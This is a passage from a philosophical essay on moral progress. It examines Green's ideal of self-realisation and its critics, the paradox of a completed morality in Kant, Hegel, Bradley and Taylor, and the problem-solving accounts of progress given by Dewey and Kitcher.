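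People's idea of the good also changed. For Aristotle, courage was a citizen-soldier's self-devotion to his state. It later included devotion to people whom the Greeks would have thought ignoble and useless. Green considers the objection that this was a decline, since the modern ideal asks people to give up valuable pleasures that the Greeks were free to enjoy. He replies that the Greek ideal was open only to a few, and only because they excluded everyone else.

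The comparison is persuasive, but it does not rely on the absolute end. Green ranks two moralities by how many people share in the good and by what the rest lose for the sake of the privileged few. A reader who had never heard of the eternal mind could follow the argument and agree with it.

Green's claim that one person's true good never conflicts with another's is more doubtful. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy questions whether any goods are free of such conflict and, if so, whether they could make up the whole of anyone's good. A planter who frees his slaves loses their labour, but Green has to say that he loses no part of his true good. It would be simpler to say that he does lose something, but had no right to it.

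### Sidgwick's objections

The utilitarian philosopher Henry Sidgwick responded in the journal *Mind* the year after the book came out. In *Green's Ethics* (1884), he found no clear and consistent ethical system in Green's book.

Green and Sidgwick disagreed partly about pleasure. Green argued that if people can desire only pleasures, they can't desire the greatest sum of pleasures, because a sum of pleasures is not a pleasure. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, this argument doesn't work against Sidgwick, who denied that people desire only pleasure. They really differed over what is desirable. Sidgwick thought that on reflection only a person's own states of consciousness are desirable for her, whereas Green also included her activities and her relations with other people.

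Sidgwick also asked what perfection a human being could aim at on Green's theory, other than greater knowledge. The question is a good one because Green argued for the eternal mind to explain how knowledge is possible, so his argument shows mainly, if anything, that this mind knows. If human perfection consists in realising this divine principle, the obvious way to become more perfect is to learn more. But Green gave knowledge too small a place in his moral ideal to accept that. He thought an uneducated person could have as good a will as a scholar, and it is hard to see how he could derive this from the existence of a mind for which all facts are related.

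Sidgwick also asked how philosophers could know how human beings are related to God. Green's answer creates another difficulty by making moral effort seem futile. If human capacities are already fully realised in the eternal mind, then the perfection people are working towards already exists, and would exist even if they did nothing.

Green could reply that perfection in the eternal mind is not yet perfection in anyone's life. A pupil who works out a proof has gained something, even though her teacher already knew it. This reply is reasonable if the pupil and the teacher are separate people, but less convincing if the pupil's mind is part of the teacher's, which is roughly how Green thinks of human beings and the eternal mind. In any case, the reply makes the value of the pupil's effort depend on what changes in her life, so her effort would be worth just as much if nobody had known the proof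 before her.

### An ideal that nobody can use

Dewey made the practical objection that Green's ideal doesn't help people analyse the situations they face. He thought a moral theory should help with particular decisions, though he did not expect it to provide rules for every case. He compared such a theory to the science that engineers use to dig a tunnel. Each tunnel has its own soil and difficulties of access, and no theory tells the engineers in advance what to do, but geology and mechanics help them analyse the conditions and work out what to do themselves.

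Dewey traced the fault to the point at which a person distinguishes herself from her wants. Green could have said that a self takes shape through its particular aims. Teaching well and being a good parent would then be part of a woman's self-realisation. Instead, Green treated the self as a unity that stands apart from every particular aim, so that no aim or series of aims could satisfy it. Dewey thought this harsher than Kant's view. Kant believed that people hardly ever act from pure reason but thought it possible, whereas on Green's theory no act could satisfy the whole self. Dewey remarked that animals are better off, since they can at least satisfy their wants.

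Green could say that the ideal still keeps people from settling for what they have, because it reminds them that something better is possible. Dewey replied that people can't work out what would be better from the bare thought of a better state. A doctor who learns only that a better treatment exists doesn't know whether to raise the dose, lower it or change the drug.

Dewey also denied that Green's end could be used to measure progress. He asked how anyone could tell whether humanity was going "backward or forward" when the end lies outside the process, is unreachable as far as we know, and recedes as people advance.

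Suppose a society stands at 3 on some scale and places perfection at 10. Later it stands at 5 but places perfection at 14. If we measure progress by distance from the ideal, the society has gone backward, from 7 points short to 9, even though it has risen from 3 to 5.

A defender of Green can answer that the end itself is fixed and only people's idea of it changes. The goal then no longer recedes, but we still can't measure progress by it, since nobody knows what it is. In the example, we can tell that the society has improved only from the scale.

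Dewey thought that Green unjustifiably relied on institutions to make up for the emptiness of the ideal. If every particular achievement falls short of the ideal simply because it is particular, then so does every institution. It is then unclear why loyalty to established morality should be a safe guide, and one might just as well conclude that people should turn against it. But that wouldn't help them either, because they still wouldn't know how to act instead. Dewey compared this to saying that a virtue is not an elephant, which is true but gives no information about either.

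Dewey concluded that "the ideal must be in the actual which it condemns", and that an external standard is no standard at all. Taken literally, the second claim is false, since a carpenter's ruler is external to the planks it measures. But the ruler and the planks both have length, and Dewey's point holds if he means that a critic needs some common ground with what she criticises. An abolitionist could appeal to the liberty that the republic already valued and guaranteed to its citizens, and point out that it denied this liberty to its slaves. Someone who said only that the country fell short of perfection would have been right, but she could have said the same after abolition.

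Dewey noticed that Green had seen part of this problem. Green held that people can pursue the ideal only as members of a society, since the ideal would mean nothing to them outside one. But he also held that society prevents them from realising the ideal, because it confines each person to the duties of a particular station.

### Why ideals look remote

Dewey believed that ideals come to look remote at certain moments in history and that Green was writing at one of them, so he did not think Green had simply made a mistake.

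On Dewey's account, people first live by a principle without being aware of it, and their institutions express it imperfectly, mixed with much else. Eventually the institutions express it well enough for someone to state it in general terms, and people then see how badly those same institutions live up to it. Until new institutions embody it better, which Dewey says may take a century, the principle seems to belong to no actual way of life. Philosophers mistake this temporary situation for a permanent one and conclude that the ideal lies beyond all possible experience.

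Dewey gives the example of Socrates. Greek life had been moving towards the idea that the self is universal, and when Socrates became conscious of this idea, it became a criticism of Greek life. Dewey's longest example is Christianity. In his view, the early Christian belief that human beings are organs of the reality of the universe, and so free, was meant as a truth about ordinary experience. But at first it only made people more aware of how unfree they were. It could not be put into practice until science, invention and new forms of social organisation had developed, and until then people thought of it as supernatural. Dewey explains Green's ideal in the same way. The theory of evolution and the growth of democracy had made people conscious of a unity in nature and society, and Green turned this unity into an ideal that nothing could satisfy.

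This explanation is attractive, but Dewey only sketches it and doesn't test it against cases that might not fit. It shows that an ideal can seem remote without coming from outside history, but not that the ideal is correct, because people could also become conscious of a bad principle and find no institutions to suit it. Dewey still writes here of a reality that realises itself in institutions, much as Hegel does, and he assumes that what emerges is an advance. He later needed a different account of improvement, and he looked for it in the idea of growth.

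### Green without the eternal mind

Dewey's objection depends on Green's ideal being nothing more than the bare unity of the self, which Green's defenders can deny. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy takes self-realisation to be the exercise of the capacities that make a person a responsible agent. Such an agent can stand back from her desires, judge which to act on and control her actions accordingly. The ideal of exercising these capacities well is abstract, but it has some content, and it is already "in the actual", as Dewey required, because people use these capacities every day.

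In *Perfect Freedom*, Brink (2024) develops this reading through Green's account of freedom. Sidgwick had objected to Kant that if people are free only when practical reason determines their will, wrongdoers are not free and so not responsible. Green avoided the problem by separating the capacity to follow practical reason from its exercise. Having the capacity is enough to make a wrongdoer responsible, even though she fails to use it properly. Brink connects this with a distinction between respect, which is due to everyone with enough of this capacity, and esteem, which people deserve in proportion to how well they use it.

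Green distinguished three kinds of freedom. A person has juridical freedom if nobody compels or restrains her, and moral freedom if she has the capacity to act for reasons. She has real or perfect freedom if she exercises that capacity well, in pursuit of her own good and the common good. Brink argues that these are stages in the perfection of freedom, and that real freedom includes the other two.

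This lets Green answer Dewey's question about how to tell forward from backward. An enslaved woman has moral freedom, since she can deliberate and act for reasons, but she has no juridical freedom until she is emancipated. If the law still forbids her to learn to read, repealing that law and opening a school will help her use her capacities. Each change is a move forward, and we can see this without knowing what a perfectly free person would be like.

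Laws that limit working hours are harder to compare, because they restrict what employers and workers may agree to, and so reduce juridical freedom in order to increase real freedom. Isaiah Berlin, the twentieth-century critic of such views, thought that philosophers who call both of these freedom hide what is lost when one is exchanged for the other. Brink replies that Green can admit this loss because he treats juridical freedom as a genuine part of freedom. Green also ranks it below real freedom, but that ranking doesn't determine how much interference a given gain would justify. He still supported limits on working hours, because he thought that merely letting people do as they like contributes nothing to true freedom. His reasons for such reforms came from what overwork and lack of schooling do to people's capacities, which supports Dewey's remark that Green was better than his theory.

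Scholars disagree about whether this part of Green's ethics can be defended without the eternal mind. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that many interpreters think the two belong together, but it argues that most of the case for self-realisation makes sense without the metaphysics. It also describes a conflict between them, since Green places self-conscious minds outside space and time but needs them to cause actions. A defender who gives up the eternal mind no longer has to answer Sidgwick's questions about God, and she can still compare societies by the capacities Green used. But she loses his main reason for thinking that moral development must have an end.

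## Whether a completed morality is possible at all

Green thought that moral development must have an end, even though nobody could describe it. But perhaps it can't have one, because something about morality prevents people from ever becoming as good as it requires, or prevents anyone from fully describing what it requires. These are separate possibilities, since people could know all their duties and still neglect some. Kant, Hegel and the British philosopher F. H. Bradley mainly asked whether people could ever become completely good.

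### Kant's endless progress

Kant, in the *Critique of Practical Reason*, argued that morality requires holiness, a will that accords perfectly with the moral law. No human being can achieve this at any moment. The most people can achieve is virtue, which means acting from respect for the law while knowing that they are always inclined to break it. But Kant also held that whatever morality requires must be possible. He concluded that people can meet the requirement only through endless progress from lower to higher degrees of moral perfection. Endless progress takes endless time, so he thought people must assume, for moral purposes, that the soul is immortal. He thought that those who reject this either relax the law until it suits them or lose themselves in fanatical dreams of becoming holy.

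Progress that never reaches holiness does not seem to satisfy a demand to be holy. Kant answers that God does not exist in time and sees the endless series as a single whole, which is in his sight "regarded as equivalent to possession" of the goal. Suppose a person gives in to temptation in 1/n of her decisions during the nth century of her existence. The share falls towards zero without reaching it. Someone who saw all the centuries at once would see her will come as close to holiness as you like, but there is no century in which it is holy. God might accept the series in place of holiness, but then morality really requires steady progress, which people can make, rather than a holiness they can't reach.

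Kant also called moral ideas such as holiness an indispensable "standard of comparison". They could serve as one even if nobody ever became holy, since a standard doesn't have to be one of the things measured against it.

Woo (2023), in *Why Kant's Hope Took a Historical Turn in Practical Philosophy*, suggests that Kant became dissatisfied with endless progress towards the highest good, in which people are virtuous and as happy as their virtue deserves. Pursuing it for ever offers no prospect of moral satisfaction, and Woo takes this to be one possible reason why Kant's later writings pay more attention to social and political progress. That progress is made by the human species, which is immortal in a sense. Pasternack, in *Postulate of Immortality in the Critique of Practical Reason and Beyond*, rejects the common view that Kant moved away from his argument for immortality, and claims that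 the textual evidence against that view is overwhelming. Whoever is right about Kant, a species that endlessly approaches holiness never reaches it, just as an immortal individual wouldn't.

### Hegel's charge

Hegel argued in *The Phenomenology of Mind* that people who think as Kant did demand the completion of morality but have to push it into "the remote infinite". On their view, moral life consists in bringing impulses and inclinations into line with duty. Anyone who succeeded completely would have nothing left to work against, and her moral consciousness would be "done away with".

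Hegel objected that Kant's followers can't easily say what a completed moral life would be like. If the struggle with inclination continued, the life would not be complete, and if the struggle stopped, the life would no longer be moral. This problem is different from the goal being far off. The builders of a cathedral may know that they will die before it is finished, but they can still describe the finished building. Hegel thought that placing the goal at an infinite distance merely made the difficulty harder to see.

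He also drew the more extreme conclusion that if only complete conformity to duty counts as moral, no actual person is moral. Kant can resist this because he allows degrees of moral perfection. One person's will can accord with duty better than another's even though neither is holy.

### Bradley's paradox

F. H. Bradley, whose brother A. C. Bradley would later publish Green's book, called Hegel's criticism "annihilating". Bradley, in *Ethical Studies* (1876), wrote that endless progress is "progress without an end", and so amounts to endless incompleteness. But he thought that the difficulty was not peculiar to Kant. His argument has three premises:

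1. Morality commands people to make the good wholly real.
2. If the good were wholly real, there would be nothing left that anyone ought to do.
3. Where there is nothing that anyone ought to do, there is no morality.

Morality therefore requires people to bring about a state in which morality no longer exists. In Bradley's words, it "aims at the cessation of that which makes it possible".

This is odd, but it isn't yet a contradiction. Many duties end when people fulfil them. Someone who repays a debt no longer has a duty to repay it, and doctors who wiped out every disease would put themselves out of work.

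To get a contradiction we need to add that a good person values the moral life for its own sake. If that life is a war against evil, she must want evil to exist, so that she can fight it, and also want it not to exist. A. E. Taylor stated the paradox in this form in a lecture, *The Goal of the Moral Life*, before trying to solve it. The good person would be like a doctor who hopes for epidemics, and we would normally say that such a doctor has misunderstood why medicine is worth practising. Taylor made a similar point against the Italian philosopher Aliotta, who thought that life gets its worth from being an eternal war. Taylor replied that people fight for something because they already think it good, and that fighting for it doesn't make it good.

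Bradley thought that morality leads beyond itself to religion, which holds that the ideal is already real. He did not conclude that people should give up morality. He also restricted the paradox, saying that morality aims to end the struggle against the bad but not to end the good will. In a late note, he added that people sometimes admire goodness that has become instinctive more than goodness that is moral in the strict sense. If a good will can outlast the struggle, then only "morality" defined narrowly to include struggle disappears, and much of the paradox depends on that definition.

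Bradley saw that endless progress also seems to make comparison impossible. If the goal is infinitely far away, every finite stage is infinitely far from it, so no stage is closer than any other. But this is a problem only if we measure progress by the distance remaining. 5 is greater than 3, though both are infinitely far from infinity. Bradley suggested, as an idea for readers to consider rather than a doctrine, that one stage of human history is higher than another if it resolves a contradiction in the lower one.

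### Spencer's fully evolved society

Spencer, who thought that relative ethics depends on absolute ethics, was happy to accept that obligation would disappear. According to Taylor, he regarded obligation as a sign that people were not yet fully adapted to their environment. In a fully evolved society, people would be fully adapted and nobody would be under any obligation. Taylor guesses that Spencer expected each generation to right some wrongs, leaving fewer for the next, while the habit of acting well grew stronger. People would need less and less effort to do what they should, until the sense of duty had no further use and died out.

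Bradley thought Spencer needed four assumptions: that the natural environment would stay the same, that the social and intellectual environment would too, that people would be born in harmony with their surroundings and remain so for life, and that nobody could any longer put their private good before the general good. He considered the last two impossible. He did not think anyone could prove the assumption about nature, and he pointed out that progress changes the social environment. Someone who invents a machine or founds a school alters the conditions to which everybody else has adapted.

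Taylor adds that Spencer himself came to believe that a society would begin to lose its complete adaptation as soon as it achieved it. These objections make a permanent state of perfect adaptation on earth very unlikely, but they don't show that the idea is incoherent.

Taylor's historical objection to Spencer is that the sense of obligation had grown as society improved. Between 1825 and 1925, public opinion increasingly held that society ought to give every citizen a chance of education, decent housing and a living wage. People recognised more obligations than their great-grandfathers had, and in Taylor's opinion they felt their own failures at least as keenly. Social change also creates new wrongs to right, as industrialisation did even while it solved other problems. One century of evidence isn't enough to establish that this pattern will last, and Spencer could reply that the sense of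 duty grows for a time before it fades. But he would then need a reason to expect the reversal, and the reasoning that Taylor attributes to him implies a steady decline.

Taylor's other objection is that people can have obligations without feeling them, and can feel them without finding them unpleasant. A man who marries without any thought of being faithful, and never is faithful, still has a duty to his wife. Most people help their neighbours gladly while knowing that they should. So if everyone in Spencer's society did what was right with pleasure, they would still have obligations and would be fulfilling them.

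This objection also undermines premise 2 of Bradley's paradox. A mother who has fed her child every day for a year has nothing to put right, but she still ought to feed the child tomorrow. If the good were wholly real today, there might be nothing left that people ought to change, but they would still be obliged to keep acting well, because the good would not remain real otherwise.

### Taylor's perfected life

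Taylor agreed that endlessly approaching holiness, as Kant describes, is not the same as reaching it. He compared Kant's good man to Achilles in Zeno's paradox, who runs after a tortoise and never catches it. He thought Kant's man was even worse off, because God has no inclinations to resist, and a human being who still has them is as far behind God after millions of years as at the start. Whether he was right depends on what holiness means. If it means having no contrary inclinations, a person who always has some gets no nearer to it. But if it means never giving in to them, she gets nearer as she gives in less often.

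Taylor's main reply to the paradox is that Kant and Spencer both mistakenly assumed that moral life consists in putting wrongs right, though Kant looked for the wrong inside the person and Spencer in her relation to her surroundings. Taylor compares this with thinking that science consists in correcting errors. If scientists corrected every existing error, they would still have new regions of truth to explore. A violinist who has mastered the bow keeps playing, because she mastered it in order to make music. In the same way, people have to unlearn indifference and ill will, but this only prepares them for the main business of moral life, which is to love others and show it in their daily actions. They could go on doing this when they had nothing left to unlearn.

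Some kinds of goodness, such as forgiving an injury or standing up to a tyrant, would have no place in such a life, where nobody injures or oppresses anyone. Taylor could accept this, since he expects morality to change greatly in form but not in spirit. The chance to forgive is also a poor reason to want more injuries.

Kant feared that a person with no unruly inclinations would no longer be human. Taylor answers that such a person would still be dependent and live through one thing after another, and so would still differ from God. He cites Green, who wrote that even in a life with no wrongs left to set right, the human soul would be conscious of a contrast between itself and an infinite spirit.

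Taylor then uses the Christian heaven as an example of how people might continue to grow in a perfected life. Everyone there sees God directly, but God is infinitely rich, so nobody sees everything. Those who see more help the others to see more, just as a friend with sharper eyes can point out things in the view from a mountain top. Progress *in* goodness therefore continues after progress *to* it has ended. Taylor connects this with Aristotle's distinction between the growth of a capacity and its exercise once it is mature.

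It is less clear whether this saves the final end, because Taylor's examples support different answers. He says that *Macbeth*, *Othello* and *King Lear* all show progress over *Hamlet*, though none of them need show progress over the other two. If heaven is like this, the people in it have reached a final end, because they are at a level they can't improve on and go on expressing it in different ways.

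But Taylor also describes a brother and sister who love each other with all their hearts as young children and again at sixty. He thinks they love better at sixty because they understand more. He says that charity grows in heaven too. If so, later states there are better than earlier ones, and no state is the best, because nobody can ever finish learning about God. The life of heaven then resembles the country whose generations score 1, 2, 3 and so on without end. On this view, people who reach heaven have no faults left to correct but still keep improving.

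Taylor's best example comes from geometry. Someone who understands the equation x² + y² = k knows perfectly well what a circle is, and nothing she discovers later will make her revise the equation. Yet even the greatest mathematician doesn't know all the properties of circles. Taylor thinks that people in heaven likewise always have more to learn, but can be sure that what they learn won't contradict what they have already seen.

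A completed morality would need neither revision nor addition. Taylor's perfected life would need no revision, but it could always be added to. Taylor keeps the idea of a single goal for which people do everything else, but gives up the idea that reaching it would complete their moral development. He might deny this, because he says the development of character could reach finality. But it is hard to see how a person's charity could grow while her character stayed the same.

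So Taylor mostly replaces the final end rather than saving it. He still answers Bradley by showing that people could overcome every wrong and have moral things left to do. That answer doesn't depend on his religious beliefs, although his hope that anyone will actually live such a life does.

### Goods that conflict

Isaiah Berlin claimed that great goods conflict with one another, so no perfect whole is possible. For example, a judge can show an offender mercy only by giving him less punishment than he deserves, which conflicts with justice. More time, money or knowledge would not enable her to be both fully just and merciful in the same case. If there are conflicts like this, no society can contain every good in full. Because the conflict would lie in the goods themselves, it would count directly against a final end that is supposed to unite them all.

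Even so, one society might be the best possible without being perfect. Suppose that only three arrangements are possible, and that they score (10, 2), (7, 7) and (2, 10) for freedom and solidarity, so no society can reach (10, 10). If the two goods count equally, (7, 7) is best, with 14 points against 12 for each of the others. If freedom counts double, (10, 2) is best, with 22 points against 21 and 14. To show that none of them is best, Berlin's defender would have to argue that nothing determines how much each good counts. That is a further claim, and it is harder to establish than the claim that goods conflict.

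Conflict between goods does not rule out a completed morality either. A completed morality would be an account of what people should do, and that account could be complete even if nobody can enjoy every good. For example, it could explain when mercy matters more than desert, when it matters less, and when a judge may choose either.

### Rules and new cases

Some philosophers doubt that a complete account of morality is possible, because they think no set of rules can cover every new case. For example, people should return what they borrow, but not a knife whose owner has become violent. We can add an exception for violent owners, but that rule would need another exception if the owner needed the knife to cut a child free from a rope.

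Taylor gives a reason to think personal relationships are especially hard to reduce to rules. Business partners can write down much of what they owe each other, though even they depend on services that no contract specifies. A husband and wife who tried to reduce their marriage to a list of services would destroy it.

The number of possible cases is not enough to prove that a completed morality is impossible. The rule "double it" covers infinitely many numbers, including ones nobody has ever thought of. A utilitarian may say that the rule "produce the most happiness" also covers every case, however hard it is to apply. The argument therefore has to show that moral considerations combine in too many ways for any finite set of principles to capture. The knife example makes this plausible, but it shows only that some specific rules fail. A more general principle might explain both these rules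 and their exceptions.

Even if no finite set of principles is enough, there could still be a right answer in every case. In 1931 the logician Kurt Gödel proved that no consistent list of axioms that a computer could generate can prove every truth about the whole numbers. Most mathematicians do not conclude that the unprovable statements are neither true nor false. Similarly, the moral truths might be complete even though no book could contain them all. The argument would therefore show that a completed morality is impossible only if it has to be something a person could write down. If it can be a body of truths that nobody could state in full, the argument shows only that nobody could possess it.

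Some new cases may have no answer until people choose one. When people began to make agreements by post, they had to decide whether an acceptance became binding when it was posted or when it arrived. Either rule might have been fair, and perhaps neither was correct beforehand. If so, the list of particular duties was incomplete. But a general account could have allowed for this by saying that people may settle such questions by agreement and should then keep to what they have agreed.

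### James and the last person

The pragmatist William James claimed that there is no final truth in ethics until the last person has had their say. This could be a claim about evidence. People learn what is wrong with a practice partly from those who suffer under it. If slaveholders had ended the discussion of slavery before enslaved people could speak, they would have left out the most important testimony. People not yet born may have equally important testimony about practices that now seem harmless.

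Understood this way, James's claim is a good reason not to declare ethics finished. But it doesn't show that no completed morality exists, or that all present beliefs are uncertain. A person who said in 1700 that slavery was wrong was right, even though many people had not yet had their say.

The claim could also be about what makes moral judgements true. What people owe to others depends partly on what those others want and ask for. Future people have not asked for anything, so some facts about what anyone will owe them may not exist yet. But a general principle could still be complete. If people ought to satisfy as many claims as they can, that principle is true before anyone knows what the claims will be. To rule this out, a defender of James would have to say that later experience can change the principles as well as the claims they cover.

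The word "until" also leaves open the possibility of a final truth once the last person has spoken, when nobody would be left to use it. Even then there might be no final truth, since the last person might die with questions still unanswered.

Suppose that someone alive today had a completed morality, with no gaps or errors. She could be sure of many things in it, such as that slavery is wrong, but it would be much harder for her to know that it was complete. A stamp collector can similarly check that each of her stamps is genuine without knowing whether the set is complete. Many people in the past were equally confident in moral codes that turned out to have serious errors. The person with the completed morality would therefore have good reason to keep listening to objections, even though all of them would be mistaken.

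## Progress as solving problems: Dewey and Kitcher

Nobody can be sure that a morality is complete, so people need a way to improve theirs without comparing it with a complete one. Dewey worked out such a method in the decades after his article on Green, and Philip Kitcher has since given it a history and a set of rules. Both start from the problems people face, without needing to know where people will end up.

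### Ends-in-view

Dewey thought that people act mostly from impulse and habit, and deliberate only when these stop working. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dewey's Moral Philosophy*, this can happen when the usual means run out, circumstances change, or people with different customs have to live together. People then have to identify the problem, imagine ways of dealing with it, and estimate the consequences of each. Dewey called the aim they settle on an end-in-view.

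Such aims come from experience. A newborn cries when it is hungry, but not in order to get anything. It learns that crying brings food, and after a while it cries to be fed. It now has an end-in-view, which it got by noticing the consequences of something it was already doing.

The encyclopedia's main example is a woman who eats ice cream out of habit until she discovers that it gives her a stomach ache. She could give it up, take pills, or look for a lactose-free kind. She chooses the lactose-free kind because the pills would be a nuisance and she expects it to taste just as good. She tests this by eating it. On Dewey's view, a value judgement is a prediction of roughly the form "try it, you'll like it", so if she doesn't like it, she has a reason to think again.

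By this point she has also changed what she wants. Dewey was therefore describing how dealing with a problem can lead people to give up the end they started with, as well as how they find the means to ends they already have.

Moral judgements are supposed to work the same way, except that more people bear the consequences. According to the encyclopedia, Dewey held that people make moral progress by making a habit of revising their value judgements in the light of the widest consequences for everyone. "For everyone" is essential, because if only his own satisfaction counted, a planter who tried slavery and liked the results would have no reason to revise his judgement.

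The ice cream example can't explain why everyone should count, because the person who chooses the ice cream is also the one who gets the stomach ache. The planter may know exactly what slavery does to his slaves and not care. Dewey could say that the planter deliberates badly, since good deliberation takes account of all the consequences, but this means that Dewey's method contains a moral commitment from the start, and experiments can't supply it. Experiments can still greatly help people who have that commitment, because many defences of slavery relied on false claims about what slaves felt and what they could do if they were free.

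### Growth and the burglar

Dewey said that growth is the only moral end, but it is not a final end, because growth is never complete. Green thought that development presupposes a state that would fulfil it, whereas Dewey thought that growth leads only to more growth. In *Democracy and Education*, as quoted in Ralston's *A More Practical Pedagogical Ideal*, Dewey wrote that a living creature lives "as truly and positively at one stage as at another", so a child is not just an unfinished adult.

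Dewey used "growth" to mean, roughly, becoming better able to learn from experience and to deal with new situations. What a pupil learns in one situation should help her understand the next. Ralston reports that critics such as Allan Bloom challenged Dewey's followers to say what people should grow towards, and expected relativism and chaos if they couldn't. After all, a burglar can also grow, by getting better at opening locks, planning his escape and choosing which houses to rob.

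Dewey answered that growth in one direction is good only if it helps a person to go on growing, and bad if it cuts off further growth. A burglar, for example, has to hide what he does, so he can't discuss it openly or learn from most of the people he meets, and the better he gets at burglary, the less reason he has to learn anything else. This test gives growth a direction without a final end, because we can ask what each step makes possible next.

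The answer works for most burglars. But suppose one of them studies metallurgy, art history and four languages for his work, and never gets caught. He may well grow more than an honest clerk who spends forty years in the same job. To explain what is wrong with his way of life, we have to mention the people he robs. Ralston quotes Dewey's biographer Alan Ryan, who thinks Dewey found his criterion of growth-promoting experience in democracy, which requires people to share and communicate their experience. The learned burglar fails that test. But if he fails because of what he does to others, a standard for one person's growth is not enough, and we also need to know how much each person's growth counts.

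Richard Rorty, a later pragmatist, thought it was a mistake to ask for any criterion of growth, because a criterion would cut the future "down to the size of the present". Ralston thinks teachers are entitled to ask for one, since they have to decide what to do in the classroom. Rorty would be right if a criterion had to describe what people will eventually become. But a teacher doesn't need to know what children will be reading at forty to see that a lesson that enables them to read new books is better than one that enables them to recite an old one.

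### Kitcher's history of ethics

In *The Ethical Project* (2011), Kitcher argued that human beings invented morality to deal with a problem and have been improving it ever since. He calls his view pragmatic naturalism. It is naturalist because it explains ethics without divine commands or a special faculty for perceiving moral truths, and pragmatist because it treats ethics as growing out of the difficulties of living together. In *The Ethical Project. A Dialogue* (2012), Mantzavinos sets out and criticises the view through an imaginary conversation between Kitcher and a sceptical student.

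The problem was what Kitcher calls altruism failure. Early humans were psychological altruists, meaning that they sometimes adjusted what they wanted to take account of what others wanted. This let them live in groups, but their altruism was limited. If one member of a band found honey and ate it all while another went hungry, the two might fight and then go through a long, tiring reconciliation, as chimpanzees still do.

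Human beings then acquired a capacity for normative guidance, the ability to follow rules. Rules could prevent quarrels that people until then could only patch up afterwards. Punishment helped to enforce the rules, and people came to internalise them as conscience. Kitcher thinks that the ethical project began at least fifty thousand years ago, when people had full language. The groups were small and needed the cooperation of every adult, which any of them could threaten to withdraw. He infers that all the adults discussed the rules together and that only rules acceptable to all of them could take hold.

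So the original function of ethics was to remedy altruism failures. Kitcher compares ethics to a technology and thinks that people make progress in it by functional refinement. A moral code improves on an earlier one if it remedies altruism failures more thoroughly, more reliably and with less trouble, much as a better lamp gives light more reliably and with less trouble. Ethics also acquires new functions. Once people had food and safety, they began to want to develop their talents and to have particular kinds of relationships, and a moral code had to deal with these desires too.

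The comparison shows what Kitcher means by "progress from". People who replaced candles with electric light overcame the smoke, fire risk and dimness of candles. They didn't need an idea of the perfect lamp, and there may be no such thing. Sodoma points out in *Functionalist Conceptions of Moral Progress and the Plurality of Ways of Life* that any theory on which morality has a function provides a criterion of this kind. A change is progressive if it helps a system of norms fulfil its function better. Such a theory allows for a best system but doesn't need one, and it doesn't imply that societies that keep improving will all end up with the same morality.

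Kitcher also defines moral truth in terms of progress, whereas most people would say that we make moral progress when we discover moral truths. For him, a moral statement is true if the corresponding rule would enter people's codes through progressive changes and survive all further progressive changes. In Mantzavinos's dialogue, the Kitcher character accepts that two traditions might both improve for ever without agreeing, and that there would then be no moral truth about the matters that divide them.

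It is uncertain how much of this history is true. Mantzavinos presents Kitcher as claiming only to say how ethics could have begun. The student replies that invisible angels could have helped the more egalitarian groups to succeed. The student's more serious alternative comes from the economist Friedrich Hayek, who thought that successful rules spread because people imitated those who did well. That explanation doesn't require people to have discussed the rules around a campfire.

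### Opening public life to women

Kitcher's main examples of moral progress are the abolition of slavery, the recognition of women's rights and the acceptance of same-sex relationships. In *Moral Progress* (2021), he adds a method, democratic contractualism, for identifying moral problems and judging solutions to them. Kellogg (2022), in his review *Philip Kitcher, "Moral Progress"*, lists the method's eleven principles and discusses the campaign for women's suffrage in the United States. Together, the principles and the suffrage example show how the method would apply to a real case.

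On Kitcher's method, a situation is problematic at first sight if some people resent that accepted morality permits it. In 1872 Virginia Minor tried to register to vote in St Louis and was turned away, and she later lost her case at the Supreme Court. Her resentment was enough to raise the question of whether her exclusion really was a problem, but not to settle it, because people can also resent things that are fair, as some men later resented having to compete with women for jobs.

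The next step is to ask whether the complaint is urgent. For Kitcher, it is if well-informed representatives of every point of view in the group, who start out sympathetic to the person complaining, would agree that it needs looking into. The group then has to find out whether the situation really is a problem. Opponents of women's suffrage said that women were too delicate for public life. According to Buchanan's *The Open-ended Normativity of the Ethical* (2012), Kitcher thinks an important first step was to convince large numbers of people that normal women actually wanted a much wider range of opportunities. Evidence can count for or against either claim. For example, when large numbers of American women went out to work towards the end of the First World War, it became harder to maintain that women were too delicate.

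Many women may not have complained, because they had been brought up to think that public life was not for them. Kitcher therefore says that societies should check from time to time, even if nobody complains, whether they are wrongly limiting the kinds of life some members may aspire to. He also anticipates the reply that nobody need listen to women about politics because politics doesn't suit them. That claim about women needs its own inquiry, so it can't be used to keep them out of the discussion.

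The proposed solution was the Nineteenth Amendment, which became law in 1920. To judge it, Kitcher would ask whether representatives of everyone affected, both before and after the change, would endorse the change. They could do so without knowing what perfect equality between men and women would be like, and while recognising problems that the vote didn't solve, such as unequal pay.

### A conversation among everyone affected

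Kitcher calls the discussion that decides these questions an ideal conversation. Every stakeholder's perspective must be represented, and the participants must rely only on claims consistent with the best available information. They must also be "mutually engaged", which roughly means that they try to understand and take account of what the others want. The early bands could discuss their rules face to face, but billions of people can't. In *The Ethical Project*, Kitcher therefore suggested that people try to simulate such a conversation by putting forward the considerations that would lead to agreement if everyone could take part.

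Kellogg quotes a commentator on Kitcher's lectures who says that much moral progress has been "a history of power", in which oppressed people eventually seized some of it. The suffragists, for example, did not get the vote through the kind of conversation Kitcher recommends. Kitcher can accept this, because he thinks progress would have been faster and more thorough if people had used his method. Kellogg objects that people's preferences rest on shared habits, which talking alone seldom changes but open conflict sometimes does.

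He may well be right about how societies change. But an ideal conversation can also help us judge a change after it has happened, however it came about. Someone who thinks that progress comes from seizing power needs a test like this. Plenty of groups have seized power and made things worse, so we can't conclude that the suffragists' victory was progress just because they won.

### Two versions of the function

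Buchanan argues that Kitcher describes the original function of ethics in two ways. Sometimes the function is to remedy altruism failures that cause serious social harm, such as fighting and tension, in order to prevent that harm. At other times it is to remedy altruism failures whether or not this is the best way to keep the peace.

The goals of remedying altruism failures and avoiding social costs can diverge. Suppose a ruling class keeps order by terror, so that there are only 5 violent quarrels a year, but the moral code ignores the wishes of 60% of people. A reform then makes the code take account of everyone. People who used to be too frightened to argue begin to do so, and the number of violent quarrels rises to 20 a year. The reform was progress if ethics is for remedying altruism failures, but it may have been a step backwards if ethics is for avoiding social costs.

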